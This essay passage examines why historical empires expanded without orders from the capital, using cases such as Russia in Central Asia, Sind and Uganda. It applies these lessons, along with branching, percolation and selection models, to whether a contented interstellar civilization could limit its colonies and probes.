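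Morrison (2014), in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a "Natural" Frontier, 1863–1865*, used the ministers' letters to work out why Russia's advance didn't stop. He thinks Gorchakov was sincere when he wrote that "the greatest difficulty consists in knowing how to stop." The 1863 plan was to join two lines of Russian forts. The war minister, Dmitri Miliutin, wanted the border to run along the summit of a mountain range he had never seen, and to move to the River Arys at some later date.

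In June 1864 the army took the towns at both ends of the mountains, but it struggled to get supplies and messages across the range. The only road between the two towns ran through Chimkent, which Khoqand still held. General Mikhail Cherniaev captured Chimkent in September without explicit orders. Gorchakov then admitted that the planners had put Chimkent on the border only because they thought it was on the Russian side of the river.

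Miliutin now decided that a river could not be the border, since the army needed both banks. He suggested a mountain spur or watershed somewhere between Chimkent and Tashkent, and wrote that Cherniaev should choose it. But Cherniaev had already attacked Tashkent and failed, losing 16 dead and 62 wounded. His commander had to learn of the assault from private letters. Cherniaev attacked again the next year and took the city, which helped provoke the ruler of Bukhara, the next state to the south, into declaring war. Cherniaev's superior also came to agree that Tashkent could not support itself, and another general used similar reasoning to justify taking the next city in 1866.

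Most historians have blamed disobedient generals for Russia's expansion in Central Asia. Morrison concludes that Cherniaev decided when the Russians advanced but not where, because the orders he received in March 1864 already named Chimkent as a future point on the border. The ministers also wanted Tashkent as a vassal state. They gave Cherniaev vague instructions about a landscape they didn't know, and rewarded him when he won. According to a Khoqandi chronicler, a Russian envoy offered the Arys River as a border in 1864, and the khanate's commander refused because he would have lost control of a tribe. Morrison doubts that the Russians would have kept the bargain. Diplomacy involving Britain, Iran and Afghanistan fixed the border in the 1880s and 1890s, though many Russian officers still wanted to move it to the Hindu Kush.

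### From India to Uganda

An empire can also expand to protect a route. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, with Alice Denny, argued in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961) that Britain took much of eastern Africa for the sake of India:

1. The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and gave Britain a much shorter route to India.
2. In 1882 a nationalist revolt in Egypt seemed to endanger the canal. Prime Minister Gladstone's government sent an army and expected to bring it home soon.
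3. Successive governments decided that leaving would be too dangerous. The last British troops left the canal in 1956.
4. Egypt depends on the Nile, so by about 1890 Prime Minister Salisbury wanted to keep other European powers away from the upper river, where they might interfere with the water.
5. The Nile flows out of Lake Victoria, and in 1894 Britain declared a protectorate over Uganda, on the lake's northern shore.

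Uganda is about 3,500 km from the Suez Canal, and it would have mattered little to India's safety even if every step in the argument for holding it was reasonable. Suppose that losing Uganda would have meant a 10% chance of losing Egypt, losing Egypt a 10% chance of losing the canal, and losing the canal a 10% chance of losing India. Losing Uganda would then have added only a 0.1% chance of losing India. But an official in Cairo, whose job was to protect Egypt, would have seen a 10% chance of losing it.

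Some historians doubt that the chain began with a concern for security. A. G. Hopkins argued in 1986 that the canal was in no danger before the British invaded, and that British investors with money in Egypt had more to lose from the revolt. If he is right, the government occupied Egypt to protect British investments and found a strategic purpose for the occupation afterwards.

### How often nobody gave the order

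These cases might be unusual, so Anderson collected every successful case he could find of territorial expansion by a great power between 1816 and 2014. In *Inadvertent Expansion* he lists 258 cases involving nine powers. A case had to meet five conditions:

- The power used force or the threat of it, which excludes purchases such as Alaska.
- The land was foreign.
- Somebody else lived there or claimed it.
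- The power meant to keep it.
- The attempt succeeded.

Anderson then looked for who had ordered each acquisition. He counted it as intentional if the head of government or the foreign, defence or colonial minister had ordered or approved it beforehand. He counted it as inadvertent if a primary source or at least two secondary sources showed that nobody in the capital had done so. Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22%) were inadvertent. Britain had 20 of these, France 19 and Russia 7.

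One of the British cases shows how a government ends up keeping land it never wanted. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, Major General Charles Napier of the East India Company decided on his own in late 1842 to seize Sind, now part of Pakistan. In February 1843 his 3,000 men defeated an army nearly four times as large, with 63 of them killed. The company's directors condemned him and called for the return of the land. Prime Minister Robert Peel privately called it "unconscionable folly".

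Britain kept Sind anyway. Gladstone, then a member of the cabinet, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". According to Anderson, leaders often accept what their agents have done because they can't recover the money and lives already spent, the public expects them to support their own soldiers, and giving up the land would hurt national pride. They are less willing to accept it if keeping the land could lead to war with a strong power, but no such power had significant interests in Sind. In 1846 British officials took part of the eastern Punjab, well north-east of Sind, and in 1849 they took the rest of the Punjab, both times without orders.

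Anderson expected inadvertent expansion to be more common where leaders had little control over their agents and ran little risk by keeping the territory. He measured control by whether the territory had a telegraph station when the power acquired it. Risk was high if, for example, the territory belonged to, bordered or was allied with another great power.

| Cases of expansion | Share that nobody in the capital had ordered |
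|---|---|
| Territory with a telegraph station | 8% |
| Territory without one | 38% |
| High risk | 9% |
| Low risk | 32% |

Telegraphs spread over time, so Anderson also controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, the type of government and other differences between cases. With these controls, a telegraph station lowered the chance that an acquisition was inadvertent by 23 percentage points, and high risk lowered it by 14. Inadvertent acquisitions were further from the capital on average (about 7,000 km against 5,500 km), but distance made no significant difference once he controlled for the other factors. This suggests that distance mattered mainly because it made communication slow before the telegraph.

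The result about risk is weaker, since it loses statistical significance when Anderson allows for cases in sub-Saharan Africa. Leaving out failed attempts could also distort the comparison. A telegraph link did not always prevent unauthorized expansion, and the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* list ten exceptions. One is western Malaya. In September 1873 the colonial secretary asked a new governor, Andrew Clarke, to look into the disorder in the Malay states. By January Clarke had persuaded the chiefs of Perak to accept a resident British adviser, and he told London afterwards. Malays killed the adviser in 1875, and Britain sent troops.

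Some cases are also hard to classify. Anderson counts Chimkent and Tashkent as inadvertent, but Morrison's evidence suggests that ministers wanted both and objected mainly to the timing. Reclassifying them would lower the inadvertent share only from 22% to 21%. Other cases may be wrongly counted as intentional, because leaders who lost control of their generals had reason to hide it. A fifth to a quarter seems a fair estimate of the inadvertent share, which means that leaders in the capital ordered or approved at least three quarters of the acquisitions beforehand.

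### Security as a pretext

Governments that expanded on purpose often said they were defending themselves. The Romans claimed to fight only just wars, to protect themselves or their allies, and many historians from Theodor Mommsen onwards largely believed them. In this "defensive imperialism" account, each expansion gave Rome new neighbours that it feared and then fought, until it ruled the Mediterranean.

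In *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), which covers 327 to 70 BC, William Harris rejected the view that Rome expanded mainly in self-defense. The Romans went to war almost every year for much of this period, whether or not anyone was threatening them. Young men from leading families had to serve in about ten campaigns before they could stand for office. A consul, one of the two highest officials, usually had one year to win military glory, and victory also brought slaves, land and plunder. Harris concluded that Romans wanted to expand and that their formal demands before declaring war are weak evidence of their motives.

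The historian Arthur Eckstein replied in 2006 that Rome's neighbours were just as warlike, and that a peaceful state might not have survived in a world without a common government. This is a good argument against the idea that the Romans were unusually aggressive, but it doesn't make their wars defensive. Both historians describe a society in which powerful people gained from war, so Rome is poor evidence about civilizations that have all they want.

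In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder found that the leaders of industrial powers that expanded so far that they harmed themselves relied on a few recurring beliefs, such as that conquest brings security, that attack has the advantage, and that one small loss will lead to many others. These beliefs were often wrong, but certain groups gained from them. In Germany before 1914, heavy industry wanted a large navy, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and each backed the other's demand. The navy alarmed Britain, the tariffs angered Russia, and Germany's leaders then cited this hostility as proof that the country needed more arms.

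Snyder's explanation could apply to a contented civilization, because a population can be satisfied as a whole while some of its members want more. Suppose a programme to claim ten systems gives power and prestige to the million people it needs, and adds a two-in-a-million risk of death for each of the ten billion people in the home system. It would kill 20,000 people on average, but an ordinary person might not bother to object to such a small risk. The million would have reason to warn of expanding aliens, and nobody could check whether those aliens existed.

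Still, claims about security are not always pretexts. Peel's anger about Sind was private, so he had no reason to fake it. A useful test of such a claim is whether the government gives up the land when the danger has passed, or when the land turns out to make the country less safe.

### Powers that stopped

When Hadrian became emperor in AD 117, his predecessor Trajan had just conquered Mesopotamia, which was already in revolt. Hadrian gave up the conquests beyond the Euphrates and turned to defending the territory Rome still held. His soldiers began building a wall across northern Britain in 122, and he spent much of his reign inspecting the frontiers.

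His successor, Antoninus Pius, advanced in Britain about 20 years later and built a second wall further north, which the army abandoned in the 160s. In the 190s the emperor Septimius Severus retook part of Mesopotamia and called it a bulwark for Syria. More than 1,600 years before Galbraith wrote about turbulent frontiers, the historian Cassius Dio, a senator at the time, complained that the conquest caused constant wars and great expense. He wrote that it brought the Romans up against new peoples, so that they were always fighting those peoples' battles.

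Ming China refrained from expansion for longer. Its founder, the Hongwu emperor, left his descendants a list of 15 countries they should not invade. His son, the Yongle emperor, invaded one of them, Vietnam, in 1406, eight years after the founder's death. He also sent large fleets as far as East Africa. The Ming court withdrew from Vietnam in 1427 after a long rebellion and ended the voyages in 1433. The dynasty lasted two more centuries and never retook Vietnam.

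Mongols raided the Ming dynasty's northern frontier. The Ming built walls and for a long time refused to trade, and in 1550 the raiders reached the outskirts of Beijing. A peace agreement in 1571 opened markets to the Mongols, and raids fell sharply. This shows that a state could quiet a border without annexing the land beyond it. The next dynasty, the Qing, instead conquered most of the Mongol lands and what is now Xinjiang.

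High costs, revolts and new rulers ended these expansions, though new rulers also restarted some of them. Hadrian's withdrawal from Mesopotamia lasted about 80 years, and the Ming withdrawal from Vietnam lasted over 200 years. If a civilization changed its policy as often as these empires did, it might order a withdrawal before settlers on a 200-year voyage arrived.

### Frontiers without neighbours

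Anderson left out land that nobody lived on or claimed, such as uninhabited islets and Antarctica, so his percentages do not apply to empty star systems. Some causes of inadvertent expansion would also be missing there:

| Cause of expansion | On Earth | Around empty stars |
|---|---|---|
| Raids across the border | Xhosa attacks, steppe nomads | None at first |
| Supplies | Garrisons needed the next farming district | A system with a star and asteroids can supply itself |
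| Trade | Tin in Malaya, for example | Very little, since shipping takes so much energy |
| Fear of looking weak | Strong in Central Asia | Weak, with few witnesses and slow news |
| Slow orders | Weeks or months | At least 4.2 years each way |
| Ambitious agents | Governors and generals | Settlers, and perhaps machines |

Raids could begin later if some of the civilization's own people became raiders. The Boers created a new frontier by leaving the Cape Colony, and dissidents who left a contented civilization could do the same by settling just outside its buffer zone. Those running the outposts at the edge might then ask to extend the zone.

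Slow communication would be a much bigger problem between stars than it was on Earth. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson invaded Spanish Florida without orders to seize it. According to an estimate in Anderson's notes, news of his first attack there took four weeks to reach Washington. A message from Proxima would take about 55 times as long to reach Earth.

An empty region also carries little risk of war with another power. In *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, Anderson concludes that inadvertent expansion is most likely when leaders have limited control and little fear of serious consequences. Both conditions would hold in a buffer zone in empty space.

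The people or machines in an outpost would still need a reason to expand. They might not care about medals, as Cherniaev did, but they would probably want to be safe. In the earlier example, the best radius for a buffer zone was 18 light years. Settlers at its edge who made the same calculation would also get 18 light years, measured from their own star. If all the settlers along the edge claimed such a zone, the whole region would have a radius of 36 light years and contain about 450 systems instead of 56. On the same assumptions, the home system would be hardly safer than with no buffer zone. This could happen without any value drift if each outpost put its own safety first, much as an official in Cairo would worry about Egypt.

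Clear instructions would help limit expansion. Miliutin's border depended on mountains and rivers that his officers knew poorly, whereas a limit of 18 light years from the home star is easy to measure. But an order to "keep the home system safe" would leave a machine as free to choose its own border as Cherniaev was.

Approval from home would also matter less than it did on Earth. Glenelg could make Governor D'Urban give up his conquest because D'Urban's troops depended on Britain for pay and supplies. A government content with one star would lose nothing it wanted by refusing to recognise a new settlement, but settlers with their own star would not need its approval. Russia's advance ended when it reached territory that mattered to Britain, but in an empty region the only objection would come from home, and it would arrive years after the settlers had begun to build.

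## Whether limited expansion can stop

Settlers at the edge of a buffer zone would have a border of their own to worry about, and so would whoever claimed the systems beyond it. The argument for the first claim seems to justify every later one:

1. A rival could use the systems next to the home star as bases, so the civilization claims them.
2. The claimed systems now belong to the territory that it has to protect.
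3. They have neighbours too, and a rival could use those as bases.
4. The civilization claims the neighbours as well, which takes it back to step 2 with a longer border.

Step 2 is mistaken. A contented civilization wants its outer systems only for the sake of its home, so losing one matters only if the loss makes the home system less safe. In the buffer zone example, the inside risk of adding another shell exceeded its benefit at about 18 light years. The regress ends there as long as planners keep measuring from the home star, but the governors of reluctant empires tended to measure from the newest border.

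There is no such stopping point if the feared rival can expand without limit. Suppose the rival can gather every system the defender leaves alone, and must use nine units to overcome each unit of defence. By the earlier formula, the defender needs a tenth of all the systems within reach. That is eight of the 77 systems within 20 light years. But a rival that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light could hold systems 100 light years away after 1,000 years, and the defender would need about 960 systems. After 10,000 years it would need almost a million.

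The defender could keep up only by growing as fast as its rival, and a neighbour would have trouble telling the two apart. If planners are guarding against an unbounded rival that they have never seen, and which may not exist, they can never confirm by observation that they have claimed enough. Better defences would let the defender avoid most of this growth. If the rival had to spend 900 units instead of nine, the defender would need only 11 systems after 1,000 years instead of 960.

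### Colonies that found colonies

A government can decide which shell will be the last, but its colonies may found others without asking. Let m be the average number of new systems that each settled system founds over its whole existence. The home system founds m colonies, those found m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected number of settled systems, counting the first, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m)

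The table also gives the chance that the expansion never ends, assuming that there is always an empty system to go to and that the number of colonies varies at random from system to system (following a Poisson distribution with mean m).

| m | Expected number of systems | Chance that expansion never ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
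| 2 | No limit | 80% |

At m = 0.9 the average is 10 systems in all, but more than half the time there are only one or two, and about 2% of the time there are more than 100. A civilization with m = 0.9 would also be very hard to tell from one with m = 1.1, because each colony might take thousands of years to found its first successor.

A low average number of colonies per system doesn't guarantee that expansion will stop, because a few colonies may found more than the rest. Suppose that loyal systems found an average of 0.5 colonies each, but one new colony in a hundred is keen on settlement, founds two others on average and passes the habit on. The overall average would be barely above 0.5, so planners who relied on it would expect about two systems in all. The loyal systems would found about one colony between them, with a 1% chance that it was a keen one, and a keen colony's line has an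 80% chance of never ending. The chance of endless expansion is therefore about 0.8%, or 8,000 in a million. The earlier examples put the whole outside risk at 50 in a million. Even if only one endless expansion in a hundred destroyed the home system, that would add a risk of about 80 in a million, and the civilization would have been safer without colonies.

### Landis's percolation model

The branching calculation leaves out crowding, since colonists from different lines will sometimes want the same star. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, allows for this. His model has three assumptions:

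- There is a maximum distance over which anyone can found a colony directly.
- Because messages take so long, each colony soon develops a culture of its own.
- Each colony has a probability P of becoming a colonizing civilization, and otherwise founds nothing.

Landis did not expect all civilizations to share one motive. In a passage that Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* quotes, he points out that some human societies explore and colonize over great distances while others have no interest in doing so.

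Physicists call this kind of problem percolation, after the way a liquid seeps through a porous material. The liquid soaks only a small patch unless enough pores connect, in which case it gets all the way through, and the change between the two is sharp. In Landis's model the change comes at a critical probability, Pc. If P is below Pc, colonization always ends after a finite number of colonies. If P is above Pc, colonization can go on without limit, though it leaves small empty pockets enclosed by non-colonizing settlements. Close to Pc, settled and empty regions can be any size.

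According to *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015), Landis placed his stars on a cubic grid, where every system has six neighbours. The critical probability on such a grid is about 0.31. It would be only 0.2 if colonies never competed for the same systems, because each colony has five neighbours besides its founder and would then produce one further expanding colony on average. Expansion will therefore still end when P is up to about 50% higher than the branching calculation allows.

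Above the critical value, a system stays empty if all six of its neighbours are non-colonizers, which has a probability of (1 − P)⁶. With P at one third, at least 9% of systems stay empty. With P at 0.9, colonists might miss only about one in a million.

In the model, expansion ends by itself if fewer than 31% of colonies want to expand, so a contented civilization would not need perfect loyalty from its colonies. But the model keeps that share fixed, and real colonies could change their minds. If no colony wanted to expand at first, and each had a 1% chance per thousand years of starting to want to, 31% of them would want to after about 37,000 years.

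The maximum distance matters even more, because without it an expander could fly past its contented neighbours. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* rejects the percolation model as unrealistic because of its unnatural assumptions. That criticism seems fair for machines that can coast for thousands of years, but it is less persuasive for living settlers, whose ships would have to keep them alive for the whole voyage.

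The positions of real stars give some idea of how far a ship would have to go. Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026) considers ships with a range of six light years. They could travel from the Sun to Alpha Centauri and Barnard's Star, and from Barnard's Star to Ross 154. They could go no further, so expansion would stop at four systems, including the Sun's. A reader pointed out that the article had overlooked Luhman 16, a pair of brown dwarfs within range of Alpha Centauri. Ships with a range of 7.7 light years could reach Tau Ceti, 12 light years away, but only by a detour of 60 light years.

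These examples lie on either side of a threshold that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculated. If stars stood still, nearly all usable systems would form one connected network once

density of usable systems × (range)³ > 0.88

At the local density of 0.0023 systems per cubic light year, ships with a range of about 7.3 light years could spread everywhere if every system is usable. If only one in ten is usable, they would need a range of about 16 light years. Machines that can use material from any asteroid would need only the shorter range. A civilization could not rely on short-range ships to limit its expansion permanently, because stars move relative to one another.

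Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, simulated colonization using the positions of real stars instead of a grid. Colonists reached the Solar System only for certain combinations of maximum distance and probability, and they could settle many systems without reaching it.

### Colonies that don't last

Landis's colonies are permanent. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues asked what happens if settlements last only for a limited time. Let X be the share of usable systems that have a settlement, T(l) the average time a settlement needs to launch a probe to another usable system, and T(s) the average time it lasts. Then

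dX/dt = X(1 − X) / T(l) − X / T(s)

Settlements multiply by reaching empty systems, so growth slows as X approaches 1, and they disappear at a steady rate. The two effects balance when

X = 1 − T(l) / T(s)

The ratio T(s)/T(l) is how many colonies a settlement would found if all its targets were empty, so it corresponds to m. The fraction of usable systems that have a settlement at any time is X = 1 − 1/m, which is half if m is 2 and 90% if m is 10. If m is below 1, settlements die out.

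Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the formula with 117 simulations, each with 10,000 systems moving at random as stars near the Sun do. Probes travelled up to 10 light years at a hundredth of the speed of light. Each run lasted 20 times as long as it typically takes for another usable system to drift into a given system's range.

The simulations broadly agreed with the formula, except that settlement sometimes persisted where the formula predicted it would die out. In one run, settlements lasted 125,000 years on average and needed about 210,000 years to launch a successful probe, so m was about 0.6. Yet settlement survived in clusters of systems that happened to lie close together, because when one settlement died, a neighbour resettled its system. A system outside the clusters had about an 89% chance of going a million years without a settlement.

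These clusters might suit a contented civilization, since they last without spreading across the galaxy. But the outposts in a buffer zone would also lie close together, so if a civilization abandoned the zone and waited for them to die out, they might sustain one another instead.

In the paper, a settlement "dies" when it permanently loses the ability to launch probes, including when its culture changes to one that doesn't settle nearby stars. The equation then counts the system as empty. This is reasonable after an extinction, but a colony that had become contented would still occupy its system and might keep others out. If every settlement that stopped expanding kept its system, expansion would end for lack of targets instead of reaching a lasting balance. If m were 2 and every system were equally easy to reach, colonists would settle about 80% of the usable systems before the last settlement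 stopped expanding.

Either way, most of the galaxy stays empty only if m is below 1. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues add that real settlements would differ in speed, range and lifetime, and that the fastest-growing ones would probably dominate the expansion.

### Why expanders come to hold the edge

Hanson turned this last point into a general argument. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, proposed that if nothing travels faster than light, selection may eventually decide how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever their ancestors wanted. Ten years later Hanson, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, set out the argument for a wave of colonists a million years from now:

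1. Colonists leave one star with a variety of habits. Some rush, and others settle down and enjoy what they have.
2. Technology has stopped improving and almost everyone has it, so nobody gains by waiting.
3. The colonists who build and launch fastest are the first to reach the next empty systems, and they send out the next generation.
4. Slower colonists fall behind. They may live well, but they are no longer at the edge.
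5. Eventually everyone at the edge grows as fast as possible and spends almost nothing on anything else.

One group is enough to start expansion past the limit. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 colonies along a border always respect the limit, but the other one and its descendants double in number every thousand years. After 10,000 years there are 1,024 of them, more than all the other colonies together, and they hold all the new territory.

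The argument depends on assumptions that Hanson acknowledges are strong. He gives at least a 5% chance that, taken together, they will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants well. Under those assumptions, only very strong coordination could prevent the race. In his example, a stable central government lasts for a million years, and every colonist tries to stop neighbours, descendants and even future selves from becoming different.

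Hanson thinks the time to establish such control is early on. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send later, better expeditions that overtake any colonists who defy it. Once its growth slows, it loses that advantage, and defiant colonists are soon too far away to catch. This is a problem for a contented civilization, whose growth has slowed almost by definition. It could partly compensate by continuing to improve its technology without using more energy or land.

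It's less clear that losing the edge would put the home system in danger. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed system can defend itself against invasion with far fewer resources than the invaders need, although destroying a system from a distance might be within an attacker's means. Colonists racing outwards would also have little reason to turn back, so a contented civilization might have more to fear from those who fell behind. Hanson expects them to find the best systems occupied, devote more resources to fighting, and struggle over newly settled systems. They would also live much closer to the home system than the colonists at the edge.

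### Racing first and stopping later

Hanson's argument seems to imply that anyone with goals other than expansion must lose. Shulman disagreed in a 2012 post on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. In his example, the Eudaimonians want to produce happy lives, while the Locusts care only about spreading. The Eudaimonians would race as hard as the Locusts and start producing happy lives once there was nowhere left to expand. Until then, their probes would need only some extra instructions. Shulman guesses that these would add perhaps a billionth to the information the probes carry and slow them by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts.

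The universe is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach. Shulman therefore thinks the race would end before a tiny handicap mattered, though it would be fatal in an endless race. In the comments, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share, but said that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

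None of this helps a group that stops early, because the Eudaimonians keep their share by being among the last to stop. A group that paused for only a century while its rivals advanced at half the speed of light would fall 50 light years behind, 5,000 times as far as the Eudaimonians fall behind on their whole journey. A contented civilization could copy the Eudaimonians and race to the furthest galaxies to keep the Locusts out. But it would then have to claim everything within reach to live undisturbed around one star, and every probe would add inside risk.

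Shulman's point about instructions is more useful to a civilization that wants to limit its expansion. If probes can carry complicated instructions for building a happy society with almost no loss of speed, they can also carry an order to stay within 18 light years of home, and error correction could preserve that order as the probes copy themselves.

*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* makes a similar case by comparing runaway probes to cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, and a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime. If about 40% of people get cancer, the same error rate per copy would give a galaxy-wide programme a runaway risk of about four in a million. For a programme of 60 systems, the risk would be negligible. The comparison favours the probes, because evolution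 tested the body's defences against cancer for hundreds of millions of years and nobody could test probes for nearly as long.

Accurate copying would preserve a probe's original orders, but it would not stop a faction at home from launching probes with different ones. Hanson's selection argument applies whether the variation comes from copying errors or from new launches.

### Whether stopping is normal

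Several writers on the Fermi paradox think civilizations usually stop growing. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in the 1980s that a civilization can last a long time only if its population grows slowly, and that a slowly growing population has little reason to settle other systems.

Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed the sustainability solution to the Fermi paradox in 2009. They argued that the lack of evidence for other civilizations is puzzling only if civilizations can keep growing exponentially, and that experience on Earth suggests they can't. Some civilizations may therefore never have spread through the galaxy, and others may have spread and then collapsed. This is a plausible limit on growth in numbers or energy use. But the civilizations discussed here would claim other star systems out of fear, and a civilization with a stable population could still have that motive.

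In 2022, Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a reason why civilizations might choose to stop expanding. They started from research on cities, which found that output and energy use rise faster than population. Such growth leads to a crisis unless an innovation resets it, and the resets have to come more and more often. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilization that has become one connected city will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them. It then burns out, unless it sees the danger in time and deliberately puts stability and well-being ahead of growth. They call this change of priorities a "homeostatic awakening", after homeostasis, the way a body keeps its condition steady. A civilization that has been through it no longer aims to expand into space.

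Their hypothesis depends on extending a pattern in human cities to whole planets, and nobody has seen a planet go through either outcome. If they are right, though, contented civilizations would be common among old ones, and would have become that way by choice. A civilization that had nearly destroyed itself by growing might also be more careful about founding colonies that could start growing again.

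In *Against the Empire* (2008), which Centauri Dreams summarises, Ćirković argued that advanced civilizations would probably not build galactic empires, although he later defended settling space against Torres's objections. He reasoned, as he later did about aggression, that the urge to fill every available niche comes from natural selection and should fade with it. He expected something more like a city-state. It would make the best use of local resources, perhaps including those of a few neighbouring systems, and watch the rest of the galaxy through observatories and small probes.

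Even the death of its star might not force such a civilization to move. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković points out that the gravitational field of the remnant, such as a white dwarf or a black hole, holds at least ten times as much energy.

Greek city-states are an awkward precedent. Ćirković cites them because they kept agents abroad, but they also founded colonies around the Mediterranean, most of which governed themselves. Syracuse, founded by settlers from Corinth in the eighth century BC, became more powerful than Corinth.

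Readers of Centauri Dreams objected that one expanding civilization is enough to fill the galaxy. The astronomer Jason Wright and others have named this problem the "monocultural fallacy". An explanation of why we see no sign of other civilizations fails if it requires every civilization, and all of its colonies, to permanently lose interest in expanding.

This is a strong objection to using contentment to explain the Fermi paradox, but a civilization can keep to its own limit if just its own members comply. While they all live around one star, they are one society, and its government can monitor the launchers. Once there are a hundred independent colonies, the objection applies to them almost as much as it does to the galaxy's separate civilizations.

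Settlement by living people might stay limited because it takes so many resources. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate for a ship that would carry 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light. Launching it would take about as much energy as a Solar System civilization of 900 billion people uses in six years. A young colony would need a long time to reach that size, which keeps m low. Self-replicating probes avoid this obstacle, so a civilization that chose them because they need few resources would also give up one of the few natural limits on expansion.

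According to Centauri Dreams, the science fiction writer Poul Anderson suggested that civilizations stay busy within a few score light years of home because every planet offers endless material for research. Explorers might be content to stop there, but this would not reassure a civilization that expected an attack from farther away.

### Conditions for a limit that holds

A contented civilization that claims a few systems has a reasonable chance of stopping there if it meets the following conditions:

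- The limit is a fixed distance from the home star. An outpost then can't justify a new claim by pointing to its own neighbours.
- The estimate of the threat does not grow with the amount of unclaimed space. If planners assume that a single enemy may hold everything they leave alone, they will never have enough.
- Outposts cannot launch anything to another star. A sentinel that can't build copies of itself has an m of exactly zero.
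- Outposts wear out, and only the home system can replace them. Each generation at home can then end the programme by doing nothing.
- The home system keeps its technology ahead of its outposts and watches its own launchers, so that it can catch a runaway in the first decades.
- The home system's defences are good enough that it can let a runaway go if it fails to catch it. Otherwise a single escape gives it an unbounded rival to fear, and the regress starts again.
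- The people who decide on new claims do not gain power or wealth from them.

Sentinels that only watch can meet all these conditions. Buffer zones have more trouble meeting them, because an outpost without factories could not hold a system against a rival that had them. If the civilization gives its outposts enough industry to fight, it also gives them most of what they need to settle the next star.
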